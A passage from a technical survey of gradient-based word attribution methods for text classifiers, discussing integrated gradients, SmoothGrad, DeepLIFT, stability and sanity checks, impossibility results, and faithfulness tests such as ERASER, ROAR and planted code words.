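2. Adjust the anchor's coordinates so that each one lies between its values at the word and at the baseline. The adjusted vector becomes the next point on the path.
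3. Repeat the search from the anchor.

For a BERT sentiment classifier, the average distance from points on the path to the nearest word's vector fell from 0.302 on the straight line to 0.249 or 0.173, depending on how the method chose anchors. The paper also reported better explanations in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset.

Enguehard objected instead that integrated gradients move all the words at once, so the intermediate text may mean something entirely different even if each vector is close to a word. His sequential version moves one word from the mask token to its actual vector and keeps the rest of the text fixed. He also found that the straight line beat Sanyal and Ren's path on almost every measure when both used the mask as a baseline. Their gains may therefore have come from compensating for a poor baseline.

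The sequential method has a drawback that follows from its own completeness formula. Before normalisation, a word's score is

$$F(\text{text}) - F(\text{text with that word masked}).$$

We can calculate this exactly, without gradients, by running the model once with the word and once with it masked. Enguehard's method approximates it with up to 50 gradient calculations per word, and took about five days to score 2,000 film reviews with BERT on one graphics processor. Masking would give the same ranking much faster. The scores also miss redundant words. For example, masking "autopsy" changes nothing while "morgue" remains in the text.

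Later results conflict on whether the choice of path matters. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, report improvements on sentiment classification and question answering from another path that stays close to real words. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) introduces a path designed for images and reports no general advantage for text, where the versions closest to a straight line usually did best. In the same tests, integrated gradients did better than gradient × input in three of four settings and worse with BERT-large.

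For large language models, the evidence is also mixed. *GrAInS* (2025) found integrated gradients the most reliable of three gradient methods. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026), which uses zero vectors as the baseline, concludes that integrated gradients perform poorly for such models. It attributes this to inputs far from the training data, where network artefacts dominate the gradients. The evidence for choosing a suitable baseline is stronger than the evidence for using any particular curved path.

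### Noisy gradients and averaging

Averaging gradients along a path helps only if the gradients are informative. In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) split the path for image classifiers at the point where the logit had completed 90 percent of its rise. In one network, this happened on average after 28 percent of the path. The remaining 72 percent accounted for only a tenth of the rise, yet its pixel scores were about 2.5 times as large overall as those from the early part. Large positive and negative scores cancelled in the sum, so completeness did not reveal the problem. Scores from the early part were more faithful and less noisy. Miglani and colleagues advise plotting the output and the gradients along the path. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023), which also used images, likewise found that gradients from the flat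 part of the path were of low quality.

Depth is one source of such noise. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with a single number as input and 200 rectified linear units per layer, then computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the derivative changed gradually from input to input, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the derivative at one input was almost useless for predicting the derivative at the next.

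Balduzzi and colleagues proved that the correlation between the derivatives at two typical inputs halves with every layer. Each input switches on half of the units in a layer, but only a quarter are on for both, so the two inputs share a shrinking fraction of their active paths. After seven layers the correlation is 1/128. Skip connections, which bypass layers, slow the decline, and with suitable normalisation the correlation falls only as one over the square root of the depth. Transformers have skip connections, but the proof does not cover attention. It also applies only to untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the effect.

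A single layer of sigmoid units does not have this problem. In the three-word example, raising "pressor" by 0.01 can change its sensitivity by at most 0.012.

SmoothGrad tries to remove the noise by averaging. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, add random noise to the input, compute the gradient, and average over $n$ noisy copies:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{\partial u}{\partial z_i}(z + \varepsilon_k).$$

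Each $\varepsilon_k$ is a vector of normally distributed noise. They observed that a pixel's derivative could vary widely between images that looked identical. Noise of 10 to 20 percent of the pixel range gave the clearest pictures, and using more than 50 copies improved them little. But they judged the results by eye, which doesn't show whether a clearer picture is also more faithful, and they describe their explanation for the improvement as a conjecture.

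For word counts, this kind of noise makes little sense. A slightly brighter pixel is still valid, but a document can't contain −0.1 mentions of "fever". Noise would give nearly every absent word a nonzero value, and about half of these values would be negative. With a large vocabulary, even small noise can outweigh the document. If a TF-IDF vector has length 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 in each of 71,001 entries has a length of about 2.7. Even for images, *AdaptGrad* (2024) finds that SmoothGrad adds noise of its own by sampling values outside the valid range.

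Smoothing also doesn't correct saturation, because the noisy copies stay close to the document. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to "pressor" would raise its average slope in document A only from 0.630 to about 0.65. If an analyst wants to average over similar documents, randomly deleting a few words is a better choice, because the clinical encoder was trained on inputs of that kind.

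### Differences instead of slopes

DeepLIFT, proposed by Shrikumar and colleagues, replaces each unit's slope with its average slope between a baseline and the actual input, much as DeepSHAP does when it links two models. In document A, the first hidden unit's input rises from 0 to 2 and its output from 0.5 to 0.881, so its average slope is 0.190, compared with a slope of 0.105 at the actual input. Multiplying the average slope by the encoder weight of 2 and the classifier weight of 3 gives 1.142. The calculation takes one backward pass, and the scores add up to the change in the logit. A refined rule treats positive and negative changes separately and splits the credit equally between "chest" and "pain". Like DeepSHAP, DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

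### Which correction suits which encoder?

For a single sigmoid layer followed by a linear classifier, integrated gradients with an empty baseline work well. DeepLIFT's basic rule gives the same scores in one pass. Each hidden unit's input changes at a constant rate along the path from the baseline to the actual input, so the unit's change in output divided by its change in input equals its average slope along that path. This equality generally fails for deeper classifiers, such as the seven-layer one in the clinical study. For those, integrated gradients with at least 20 steps are safer, along with a check that the scores sum to the difference between the classifier's outputs at the actual input and the baseline.

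Comparing the sum of gradient × input over all the words with the actual change in output from the baseline can quickly show whether a correction is needed. In document A, the mismatch reveals the saturation. A close match is less informative, because errors for different words can cancel.

For a deep encoder trained with masks, integrated gradients should start from the mask token, and a plot of the logit along the path will show how much of the curve is flat. For an autoregressive model, no baseline is as well supported. AttnLRP's relevance rules don't need a path from a baseline, and they did better than integrated gradients on the two language-model tasks described earlier. With either type of encoder, replacing tokens and rerunning the model directly checks the highest-ranked words. Words with similar meanings should also be replaced together, since replacing them one at a time can miss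 their effect.

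## How stable are gradient scores, and do they depend on what the model learned?

A word ranking should stay roughly the same when a document changes in ways that barely affect the prediction, and it should change when the model's weights do. Gradient scores do not always meet these conditions, sometimes because the scoring method is flawed and sometimes because the scores correctly describe an erratic model.

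### Nearly identical inputs

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, tested whether images that look the same get similar pixel scores. They randomly shifted every pixel value up or down by 8 in 512 photographs that a network had classified correctly. The predicted class stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30 percent of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels remained in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from gradients, integrated gradients or DeepLIFT. Changes designed to disrupt the scores changed them more, and integrated gradients were the hardest of the three to disrupt.

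The overlap figure makes random changes seem more disruptive than they look on a score map. Ghorbani and colleagues note that these changes left the overall shape of the maps largely intact and disturbed only local areas. Local disturbances matter more in a word list, because readers look at which individual words are on it.

To explain the effect, Ghorbani and colleagues use the Hessian $H$, the class score's table of second derivatives. A small change $\delta$ in the input changes the gradient by approximately $H\delta$. In a linear model $H$ is zero, so the scores can't move. For a single nonlinear unit with output $g(w \cdot x)$, the relative change in each feature's sensitivity is

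$$\frac{g''(w\cdot x)}{g'(w\cdot x)}\; w\cdot\delta.$$

This expression is the same for every feature, so a single unit can rescale the scores but not reorder them. Reordering requires at least two units whose slopes change by different proportions, as they do between documents A and B in the three-word example.

The formula also shows why inputs with many features are easier to disrupt deliberately. Suppose $w$ has length 1 and spreads its weight equally over 100 features. Moving each feature by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign raises $w \cdot \delta$ by 0.1, or by 1 if there are 10,000 features. But if the directions are random, $w \cdot \delta$ is typically only about 0.01 in both cases. The number of features therefore doesn't explain why random changes were so disruptive. The shattered gradients that Balduzzi and colleagues found in deep networks are a more likely cause.

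The gradient correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, but that sensitivity changes quickly between them. Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that gradients are wrong, and they suggest that converting inputs to discrete values might help. Text is already discrete, but replacing a word, the smallest possible change, is a large step for the model.

Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*, tested steps of this size. For each of 200 texts from each of three data sets, they replaced up to four words with synonyms, searching for the replacements that changed the word ranking most. The predicted probability could move by at most 0.1 for BERT and 0.2 for a BiLSTM, an older network that reads text in both directions. The rank correlations between the original and new scores ranged as follows over the three data sets:

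| Score | BERT | BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Length of gradient | 0.80 to 0.85 | 0.81 to 0.89 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.73 to 0.79 | 0.77 to 0.85 |
| Gradient × input | 0.34 to 0.56 | 0.69 to 0.81 |
| Random scores | −0.39 to −0.25 | −0.38 to −0.24 |

Random scores have negative correlations because the search is for the worst case. Gradient × input is much less stable on BERT than the length of the gradient. Yin and colleagues suspect that when the gradient is small, positive and negative terms in the dot product cancel, leaving scores too close together to rank reliably, but they say this needs further testing. The factor $p(1-p)$ can't explain the instability, because with two classes it multiplies every word's score by the same number.

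Some of the replacements were not really synonyms. In one business story, "general motors" became "comprehensive motors" and "billion" became "trillion". The rank correlation for DeepLIFT was 0.317, although the predicted probability hardly changed. A model could reasonably use different words to classify the damaged text, and Yin and colleagues acknowledge that low stability may come from the model instead of the scoring method. They criticize deletion tests for leaving broken sentences unlike those in the training data, but poor synonyms cause a milder version of the same problem.

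High stability isn't evidence of faithfulness. A method that always ranked words by their order in the text would have a correlation of 1 in this test without using the model.

Scores can also change when the input's content and the model's predictions stay the same. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compares two networks that classify the same handwritten digits. One takes pixel values from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0, and their outputs are identical. Their gradients are identical too, but gradient × input and integrated gradients with a baseline of zero give different scores for the two networks. Using a black image as the baseline removes the difference for integrated gradients, because the baseline is then 0 in the first network and −1 in the second. Token embeddings have the same problem, and they have no equivalent of a black image to use as the baseline.

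### Scrambled weights

If a score reflects what a network has learned, it should change when the network's weights are destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from output to input, and comparing the pixel scores before and after each step.

Gradient scores changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. So did scores from Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image using a late layer of the network. Scores from Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values during the backward pass, hardly changed even when all the weights were random, and neither did scores from combining it with Grad-CAM. A method that gives the same scores for a trained and an untrained network can't explain what the network learned.

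Maps from gradient × input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, and the rank correlation of their absolute scores remained high. But the correlation of the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, and again the signs changed but the structure of the input remained visible. They found that the input dominates the product of gradient and input, especially when most input values are zero.

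A bag of words is an extreme case. Suppose a patient's notes contain 2,000 of the 71,001 vocabulary words, and two models give those 2,000 words unrelated gradient × input scores. The other 69,001 words score zero in both models. Over the full vocabulary, the rank correlation of the absolute scores would be above 0.999, because both models rank the words in the notes above the absent ones. The comparison should therefore include only words in the document and keep the signs of their scores.

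Sensitivities don't have this problem, but an unsigned ranking can still reveal little about the classifier. In the three-word example, we can keep the encoder and replace the classifier's weights, 3 and 2, with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At document A, this gives:

| Word | Sensitivity with trained classifier | Root mean square over random classifiers |
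|---|---|---|
| pressor | 0.630 | 0.210 |
| ventilator | 0.815 | 0.271 |
| walking | −1.000 | 0.500 |

The order by size is the same in both columns. About 59 percent of random classifiers reproduce it exactly, compared with 17 percent if all six orders were equally likely. Only a quarter of random classifiers match the trained classifier on all three signs. Most of what the classifier learned is therefore in the signs, which the root-mean-square significance score discards. Anyone who publishes such a ranking can repeat this test on their own encoder. If a word ranks just as high with random classifiers, its position may come mainly from the encoder.

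Later work supports the test's main result for ordinary gradients but raises doubts about how much the test can show. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, on images, scores from DeepLIFT and from every method that leaves the backward pass unmodified changed when the weights were randomized. With integrated gradients, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was randomized.

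*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results depend on the images. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, the saliency maps for a trained and an untrained network may both highlight that object. The paper therefore uses images constructed to contain several objects, only one of which determines the label. On these tasks, Guided Backpropagation and ordinary gradients both passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either.

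The test is also easy to pass, because even scores that are mostly noise will change when the weights do. A pass therefore rules out only methods that ignore the weights.

### Many sets of logits, the same probabilities

A softmax classifier's probabilities don't determine its logits, so they don't determine the gradients of its logits either. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, show this by adding the same function $g$ of the input to every logit. With $u_k$ for the logit of class $k$ and $z$ for the document:

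$$\begin{aligned}
\tilde u_k(z) &= u_k(z) + g(z) \quad \text{for every class } k,\\[4pt]
\tilde p_c &= \frac{e^{u_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{u_k+g}} = \frac{e^{g}\,e^{u_c}}{e^{g}\sum_k e^{u_k}} = p_c,\\[4pt]
\frac{\partial \tilde u_c}{\partial z_i} &= \frac{\partial u_c}{\partial z_i} + \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_i}.
\end{aligned}$$

The probabilities are the same for every possible document, but the logit's gradient can be anything, depending on $g$.

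We can apply this to document A by writing the three-word classifier with two logits, $u$ for death and 0 for survival. If we add five times the value of "walking" to both logits, the death logit's sensitivity to "walking" changes from −1 to +4, so the word appears to be strong evidence for death. But adding "walking" to the document still lowers the predicted probability of death from 0.758 to 0.594. The added term cancels in the difference between the two logits, so that difference still has a sensitivity of −1.

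We should therefore compute scores for either a probability or a difference between logits. The difference is usually better for a confident prediction, because the probability's sensitivities are close to zero. With more than two classes, we can subtract the logit of a chosen rival class or the average of all the logits. A two-class model with a single logit needs no correction, since that logit is already a difference.

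Published comparisons disagree about how much it matters whether gradients are taken of the logit or the probability. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) argues that gradients of the probability best capture an input's effect on a class. Its preliminary tests with the logarithm of the probability gave mostly similar results. But *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found, in tests on images, that gradients and integrated gradients located the relevant area better when applied to logits.

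Logit gradients often look sensible, which is puzzling if they can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit also estimates, up to a constant, how typical an input is of its class. To test this, they trained an image classifier with an extra term in the loss that made this estimate match the data more closely. The gradients became more structured and more useful as explanations, while making the match worse had the opposite effect. The extra term reduced accuracy from 78.0 to 72.2 percent, although other settings did better. If Srinivas and Fleuret are right, a word can have a high logit sensitivity because it is typical of hospital notes in general, even if it doesn't help to separate the classes.

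Even when we explain probabilities, the gradient isn't unique in every sense. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that two models can have nearly the same loss but very different loss gradients. For example, adding $0.001\sin(1000x)$ to an output changes it by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by as much as 1. People can also deliberately alter a model to make its gradients misleading while preserving its predictions, which Sarpong and Commey describe as well documented.

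### Predictions from one or two words

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) repeatedly removed a low-scoring word from a text and recalculated the scores, for as long as the prediction stayed the same. They tried several orders of removal to find the shortest possible text. They scored each word by the dot product of its embedding and its gradient, which led them to remove the same words as testing the deletion of each word in turn.

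Feng and colleagues applied this to questions about a paragraph (SQuAD), questions about an image (VQA), and pairs of sentences that a model compares (SNLI), shortening only the question or one sentence of the pair. On average, 1.5 to 2.3 words were enough to keep the prediction. In one case, they shortened "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on ?" to "did", and the model gave the same correct answer, with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91.

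People could not do the same. On SQuAD, crowd workers' scores fell from 81 with the full questions to 32 with the shortened ones, and on VQA their accuracy fell from 76 to 41 percent. When asked to choose between a shortened text and one with words removed at random, the workers split almost evenly on most tasks.

The tasks may explain part of this. The SQuAD model still had the full paragraph, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that SNLI sentences contain clues that let a model predict the answer without reading the other sentence. But they argue that the main cause is overconfidence. The models never learned to be uncertain about inputs that support no answer, so they remained confident when the text became meaningless. They found similar results in sentiment analysis, where the model reads a single text.

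This has two consequences for word scores. Low scores don't show that a group of words is unnecessary in the ordinary sense, because the model may keep its prediction without them only because it behaves unreasonably. Removing words can also change the scores sharply. In one question, "advertisement" was the most important word at one step and the least important at the next, although only the lowest-scoring word had been removed. The words that remained were often not the ones that scored highest in the full text, so a ranking computed on the full document doesn't identify a set of words sufficient for the prediction.

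The clinical encoder may be vulnerable too. Its training removed only 5 percent of the entries in each patient's vector, so it was never trained to represent a note with nearly all of its words missing.

To remedy this, Feng and colleagues trained the models further to give uncertain predictions on the shortened texts. On SQuAD, the average number of words needed to keep the prediction rose from 2.3 to 5.0, with no loss of accuracy on normal questions. Workers' scores on the shortened questions rose from 32 to 52. Training on randomly shortened texts did not help. This suggests that the problem lies at least partly in the models, since changing them made the gradient scores more sensible.

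### The impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

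The theorem is about using a feature's score to decide between two descriptions of the model near a given input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it". It has three conditions:

- The feature can take any value in an interval that extends beyond the neighbourhood in question.
- The baseline, or at least part of a distribution of baselines, lies in that interval but outside the neighbourhood.
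- The possible models include enough piecewise linear functions that either behaviour near the input can occur with many different behaviours elsewhere. Reasonably large networks of rectified linear units meet this condition.

Under these conditions, no rule based only on the scores is guaranteed to do better than random guessing. This is a worst-case result, because the guarantee has to hold for every model that fits either description.

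One feature is enough to show why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input be 2, and compare

$$f_1(x) = \frac{x}{2}, \qquad f_2(x) = \min(2x,\; 3 - x).$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1. But increasing $x$ slightly from 2 raises $f_1$ and lowers $f_2$. The score measures the total change from the baseline to the input, which doesn't determine whether the function is rising or falling there. The argument extends to models with many features because linearity lets us add functions of the other features without changing this one's score.

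A positive score from integrated gradients therefore doesn't guarantee that more of the word would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't guarantee that changing the word would leave the output the same. Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, not just in the worst case, in experiments on eight image and tabular data sets.

Several approaches remain usable despite the theorem. Most attribution methods work for linear models. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they correctly describe infinitesimal changes. For larger changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can directly answer a precisely stated question. The theorem shows that completeness and linearity don't make a method reliable for predicting the effect of a change. Integrated gradients satisfy both properties, so Sarpong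 and Commey's description of the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements is misleading.

The proof also assumes continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say it can be extended to discrete inputs with more than a few values. Those might include the count of a common word, but not a word that is only present or absent. If such a word doesn't interact with others, its score from a complete and linear method, relative to an empty document, equals the effect of deleting it. If it does interact, the score and the deletion effect can differ, as they did for "ventilator" in document B.

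### Training the model again

Two training runs that differ only in their random seed can produce models with similar accuracy but different word rankings. A bootstrap over documents doesn't measure this variation. The NeuralSens experiment that measured it used only independent inputs. Yin and colleagues averaged their results over models from three seeds but didn't report how well the rankings agreed between seeds.

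Correlated words make disagreement more likely. If "pressor" and "pressors" always occur together with equal values, a linear classifier on the bag of words could give them weights of 3 and 0, 0 and 3, or 1.5 and 1.5. Its predictions would be identical, so the data can't determine how to rank the two words. Penalising the sum of squared weights would lead to 1.5 and 1.5, since the sum is then 4.5 instead of 9, but without such a penalty the result can depend on the starting weights.

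*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a general theorem that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. "Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, not that the scores add up to the change in output. If equally good models rank the two words in opposite orders, a faithful method must report both orders, but a stable method must report the same order each time. A method can be both faithful and stable only by leaving the two words unranked, which makes the ranking incomplete. The paper includes a computer-checked proof.

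A frozen encoder limits this variation, because words with similar encoder weights have similar sensitivities under any classifier. Retraining the classifier could easily reverse the order of "pressor" and "pressors", but the two words would usually stay near each other in the list. If the classifier is a logistic regression with a penalty on squared weights, training has a single best solution, so the seed should make almost no difference.

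Retraining the encoder removes this protection. The new encoder may represent the two words differently, or represent one of them poorly, which affects every classifier built on it. Varying the encoder and classifier seeds separately shows which stage causes the variation in scores. This involves training several classifiers on one encoder, then several encoders with a classifier for each, and scoring the same documents each time.

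If near-synonyms keep swapping ranks, an analyst can report them as a group or give the range of ranks for each word. Averaging scores over several models gives a more stable list, but that list describes what the training procedure tends to produce. To explain a decision by the model in use, the analyst must use scores from that model, even if another training run would have ranked the words differently.

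## How are word rankings tested, and how do gradient methods score?

The model may have based its prediction on other words even when a list headed by "vasopressin" and "dnr" makes sense to a doctor. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) call an explanation plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model relied on the words it picks out. Their benchmark, *ERASER*, has seven text datasets in which people marked the evidence for each label. Comparing a ranking with those marks measures only plausibility. To test faithfulness, researchers change the text or the model and observe the result.

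### Removing words and rerunning the model

DeYoung and colleagues propose two measures of faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability when we remove the highest-ranked words, and sufficiency measures whether those words are enough by themselves. If $p(x)$ is the probability for the whole text and $S$ is the set of highest-ranked words,

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \text{ without } S), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(S \text{ alone}).$$

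A good ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. Both depend on the size of $S$, so researchers usually average them over several sizes.

For example, the three-word model gives a probability of death of 0.710 for a document C that contains "pressor", "ventilator" and "walking" once each.

| Words in $S$ | Probability without them | Comprehensiveness | Probability with only them | Sufficiency |
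|---|---|---|---|---|
| pressor | 0.558 | 0.153 | 0.758 | −0.048 |
| ventilator | 0.594 | 0.116 | 0.760 | −0.050 |
| walking | 0.861 | −0.151 | 0.318 | 0.392 |
| pressor, ventilator | 0.318 | 0.392 | 0.861 | −0.151 |

The sensitivities of the logit are 0.271 for "pressor", 0.529 for "ventilator" and −0.786 for "walking". Gradient × input therefore ranks "ventilator" as the main evidence for death and scores 0.116. The best possible choice would have scored 0.153, and a word chosen at random would score 0.039 on average.

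An unsigned ranking, like the significance score, puts "walking" first and gets a comprehensiveness of −0.151, which is worse than random, even though "walking" is the word with the highest sensitivity. Only words that support the prediction raise comprehensiveness, so an unsigned ranking needs a different measure, such as the absolute change in the logit.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (Delaunay, 2026) reports comprehensiveness for both the probability and the logit because probabilities saturate. In one example, removing one of two redundant warning signs from a medical note lowers the logit from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943.

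Deletion tests favour methods that compute their scores by deleting words, such as LIME and KernelSHAP. These tests are more informative for sets of words than for single words, because we can measure a single word's effect exactly by deleting it. A note with 2,000 distinct words has about $3 \times 10^{26}$ possible sets of ten, which is too many to test.

### Text unlike the training data

Removing a text's most important words may leave a text unlike anything the model saw in training. The output may then change because the text is strange, not because the words mattered. It may also fail to change when it should, as in Feng and colleagues' experiments, where models stayed confident about questions reduced to one or two words.

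Delaunay's audit gives an idea of how much the method of removal matters. It covers language models that return class probabilities in a single pass, and it compares leave-one-out deletion, LIME and two versions of KernelSHAP, but no gradient methods. For 100 texts, Delaunay either deleted the highest-ranked words or replaced them with the string "[MASK]", which the models had not seen in pretraining. On a task that asks whether one sentence follows from another, the smallest model gave these comprehensiveness scores:

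| Method | Words deleted | Words replaced by a mask |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.591 | 0.526 |
| LIME | 0.663 | 0.577 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.658 | 0.584 |
| KernelSHAP on the logit | 0.664 | 0.598 |
| Random order | 0.195 | 0.297 |

With masks, the best method's score fell from 0.664 to 0.598, while the random order's rose from 0.195 to 0.297. The gap between them shrank by more than a third, from 0.469 to 0.301. The masks themselves seem to cause part of the change in output, whichever words they replace. Without the random control, the method would appear to have lost only a tenth of its score.

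For the clinical encoder, we can estimate how much deletion is safe. Its training removed a random 5 percent of each patient's entries, or about 100 of 2,000 distinct words. Deleting ten or twenty words is well within that range, but a sufficiency test that keeps only twenty words is far outside it. Even a small deletion can be unusual, though. Because training removed words at random, three particular words, such as "vasopressin", "pressors" and "levophed", would be removed together only about once in 8,000 times.

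### Retraining after removal

Retraining the model on texts with words removed ensures that such texts resemble its training data. *ROAR* (remove and retrain), the procedure in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), removes the input features that a method ranks highest, trains a new model on the rest, and measures the loss of accuracy. A large loss means the removed features held information the new model couldn't get from the rest. In a test on artificial data, accuracy fell only when informative features began to be removed, after 75 percent of all features were gone.

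The benchmark repeats training five times for each method at each amount of removal. Comparing four rankings at five amounts would therefore take 100 training runs, and a random control would add another 25.

The larger drawback, which Sushil and colleagues raised, is that the new model may rely on other words. For example, it can use "pressors" in place of "pressor" and lose no accuracy. According to the benchmark's discussion, when inputs are completely redundant, accuracy may not fall until all of them are removed. Retraining is therefore a better test of which words carry information about the labels than of which words a particular model uses.

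In a two-stage pipeline, we also have to decide what to retrain. If we retrain only the classifier, the encoder still receives unfamiliar texts. Retraining the encoder as well changes the dense representation and leaves little of the original model.

Removing words can also reveal a post's topic. Suppose we remove from each newsgroup post the words that are the strongest evidence for its predicted topic. "Circuit" disappears from the posts about electronics but stays in a medical post that mentions one. A new classifier can learn that a post containing "circuit" is not about electronics and stay accurate, so the ranking looks bad even if it was right. Removing the same list of words from every document avoids this, and it suits a significance score, which already gives a single list.

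*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a further "persistent blurriness bias" in such tests. This bias is a concern for images, where neighbouring pixels can have similar scores, but the entries of a bag of words have no neighbours in that sense.

### Planted words

Another approach is to set up a model so that we already know which word decides its output. Delaunay instructs the model to classify a routine medical note as an emergency if it contains an arbitrary code word such as "velvet" or "cobalt". The smallest model followed only 33.7 percent of the rules, compared with 88.4 to 96.5 percent for the larger ones, so the test uses only cases in which the model followed the rule. Where a single code word decided the outcome, removing it lowered the predicted probability of an emergency from about 0.98 to below 0.01.

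The score is the share of code words among the highest-ranked words, counting as many words as there are code words in the note:

| Rule | Leave-one-out | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One code word | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Either of two | 0.714 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Any of three | 0.643 | 0.571 | 1.000 | 0.405 |
| Both of two | 1.000 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.231 |

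Finding a single planted word is too easy a test to distinguish the methods. Redundant planted words are much harder for leave-one-out, and probably for plain gradients too, since both methods miss "autopsy" and "morgue" when a note contains both. Integrated gradients gave those two words equal credit, so they might do as well as KernelSHAP, but Delaunay tested neither gradient method. The random order scored 0.405 in the third row after zeros in the first two, which suggests that the control used too few random orders to be reliable.

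Planting evidence in the data is a weaker test than planting a rule, because the model may not use the evidence. In another of Delaunay's tests, artificial medical notes contained sentences that determined the correct urgency. Leave-one-out had the largest share of its top words in those sentences, at 0.551, compared with 0.483 for KernelSHAP and 0.325 for a random order. Yet its comprehensiveness was the lowest of the four methods, at 0.433. The model classified only 64 percent of these notes correctly, so it did not always base its output on the planted sentences. Scoring only the correctly classified notes, as Delaunay did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

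A frozen encoder creates a further difficulty. Suppose we train a new classifier on the three-word encoder, using labels that depend only on "ventilator". The encoder weights are (2, 0) for "pressor", (1, 1) for "ventilator" and (0, −2) for "walking", and the middle column is half the first minus half the third. For any classifier and any document, therefore,

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial z_{\text{ventilator}}} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\partial u}{\partial z_{\text{pressor}}} - \frac{\partial u}{\partial z_{\text{walking}}}\right).$$

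The sensitivity to "ventilator" can never exceed, in size, the larger of the sensitivities to the other two words, so "ventilator" can at best tie for first place, even though it alone determines the labels. The ranking is still correct, because any classifier built on this encoder that responds to "ventilator" must respond at least as strongly to one of the other words. In a two-stage pipeline, a planted word is a fair test of a ranking only after we have measured how the finished model responds to it.

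### Gradient methods against random scores

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) compared several gradient methods with random scores on language models. They began with an existing test that removes words at random rather than by rank. It keeps each word's embedding with a probability equal to the word's score, which lies between 0 and 1, and replaces the other embeddings with zeros. Sufficiency measures how much smaller the change in the output distribution is than when every word is zeroed, as a fraction of that larger change. If zeroing every word moves the distribution by 0.8 and zeroing only the removed words moves it by 0.6, the sufficiency is 0.25. A higher number is better, unlike in DeYoung and colleagues' version.

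The flaw is that a method with higher average scores keeps more of the text. A method that gave every word 0.5 would usually beat one that gave every word 0.1, though neither distinguishes between words at all. On film reviews from IMDb, with the model Llama-3.1-8B, the effect was large:

| Method | Average number of words kept | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 21 | 0.087 |
| Gradient × input | 19 | 0.086 |
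| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 |

Random scores beat all four established gradient methods. They also came close to Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, which combines gradients with attention.

To correct this, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that their average equals a fixed target. With $\alpha = 1/2$, for example, scores of 0.25 and 0.81 become 0.5 and 0.9, and their average rises from 0.53 to 0.70. The ranking of the words stays the same, but every method keeps the same expected number of words. They repeat the test for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

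They applied the corrected test to Llama and Mistral-7B on five datasets, three for classification and two for text generation. The established gradient methods now beat random scores on sufficiency with both models, by 0.07 to 0.10 on average. On comprehensiveness, the same methods beat random scores by 0.09 to 0.11 with one model, but ranged from 0.01 below random to 0.02 above it with the other.

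The gradient methods did poorly on the film reviews, which are the closest of these tasks to ordinary text classification. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from reviews, random scores had higher comprehensiveness than all four established methods with both models. On the longer IMDb reviews, this happened with only one model. Huang and Chan also found that methods generally beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. They don't know whether this is because the models need context or because the highest-ranked words are in the wrong order.

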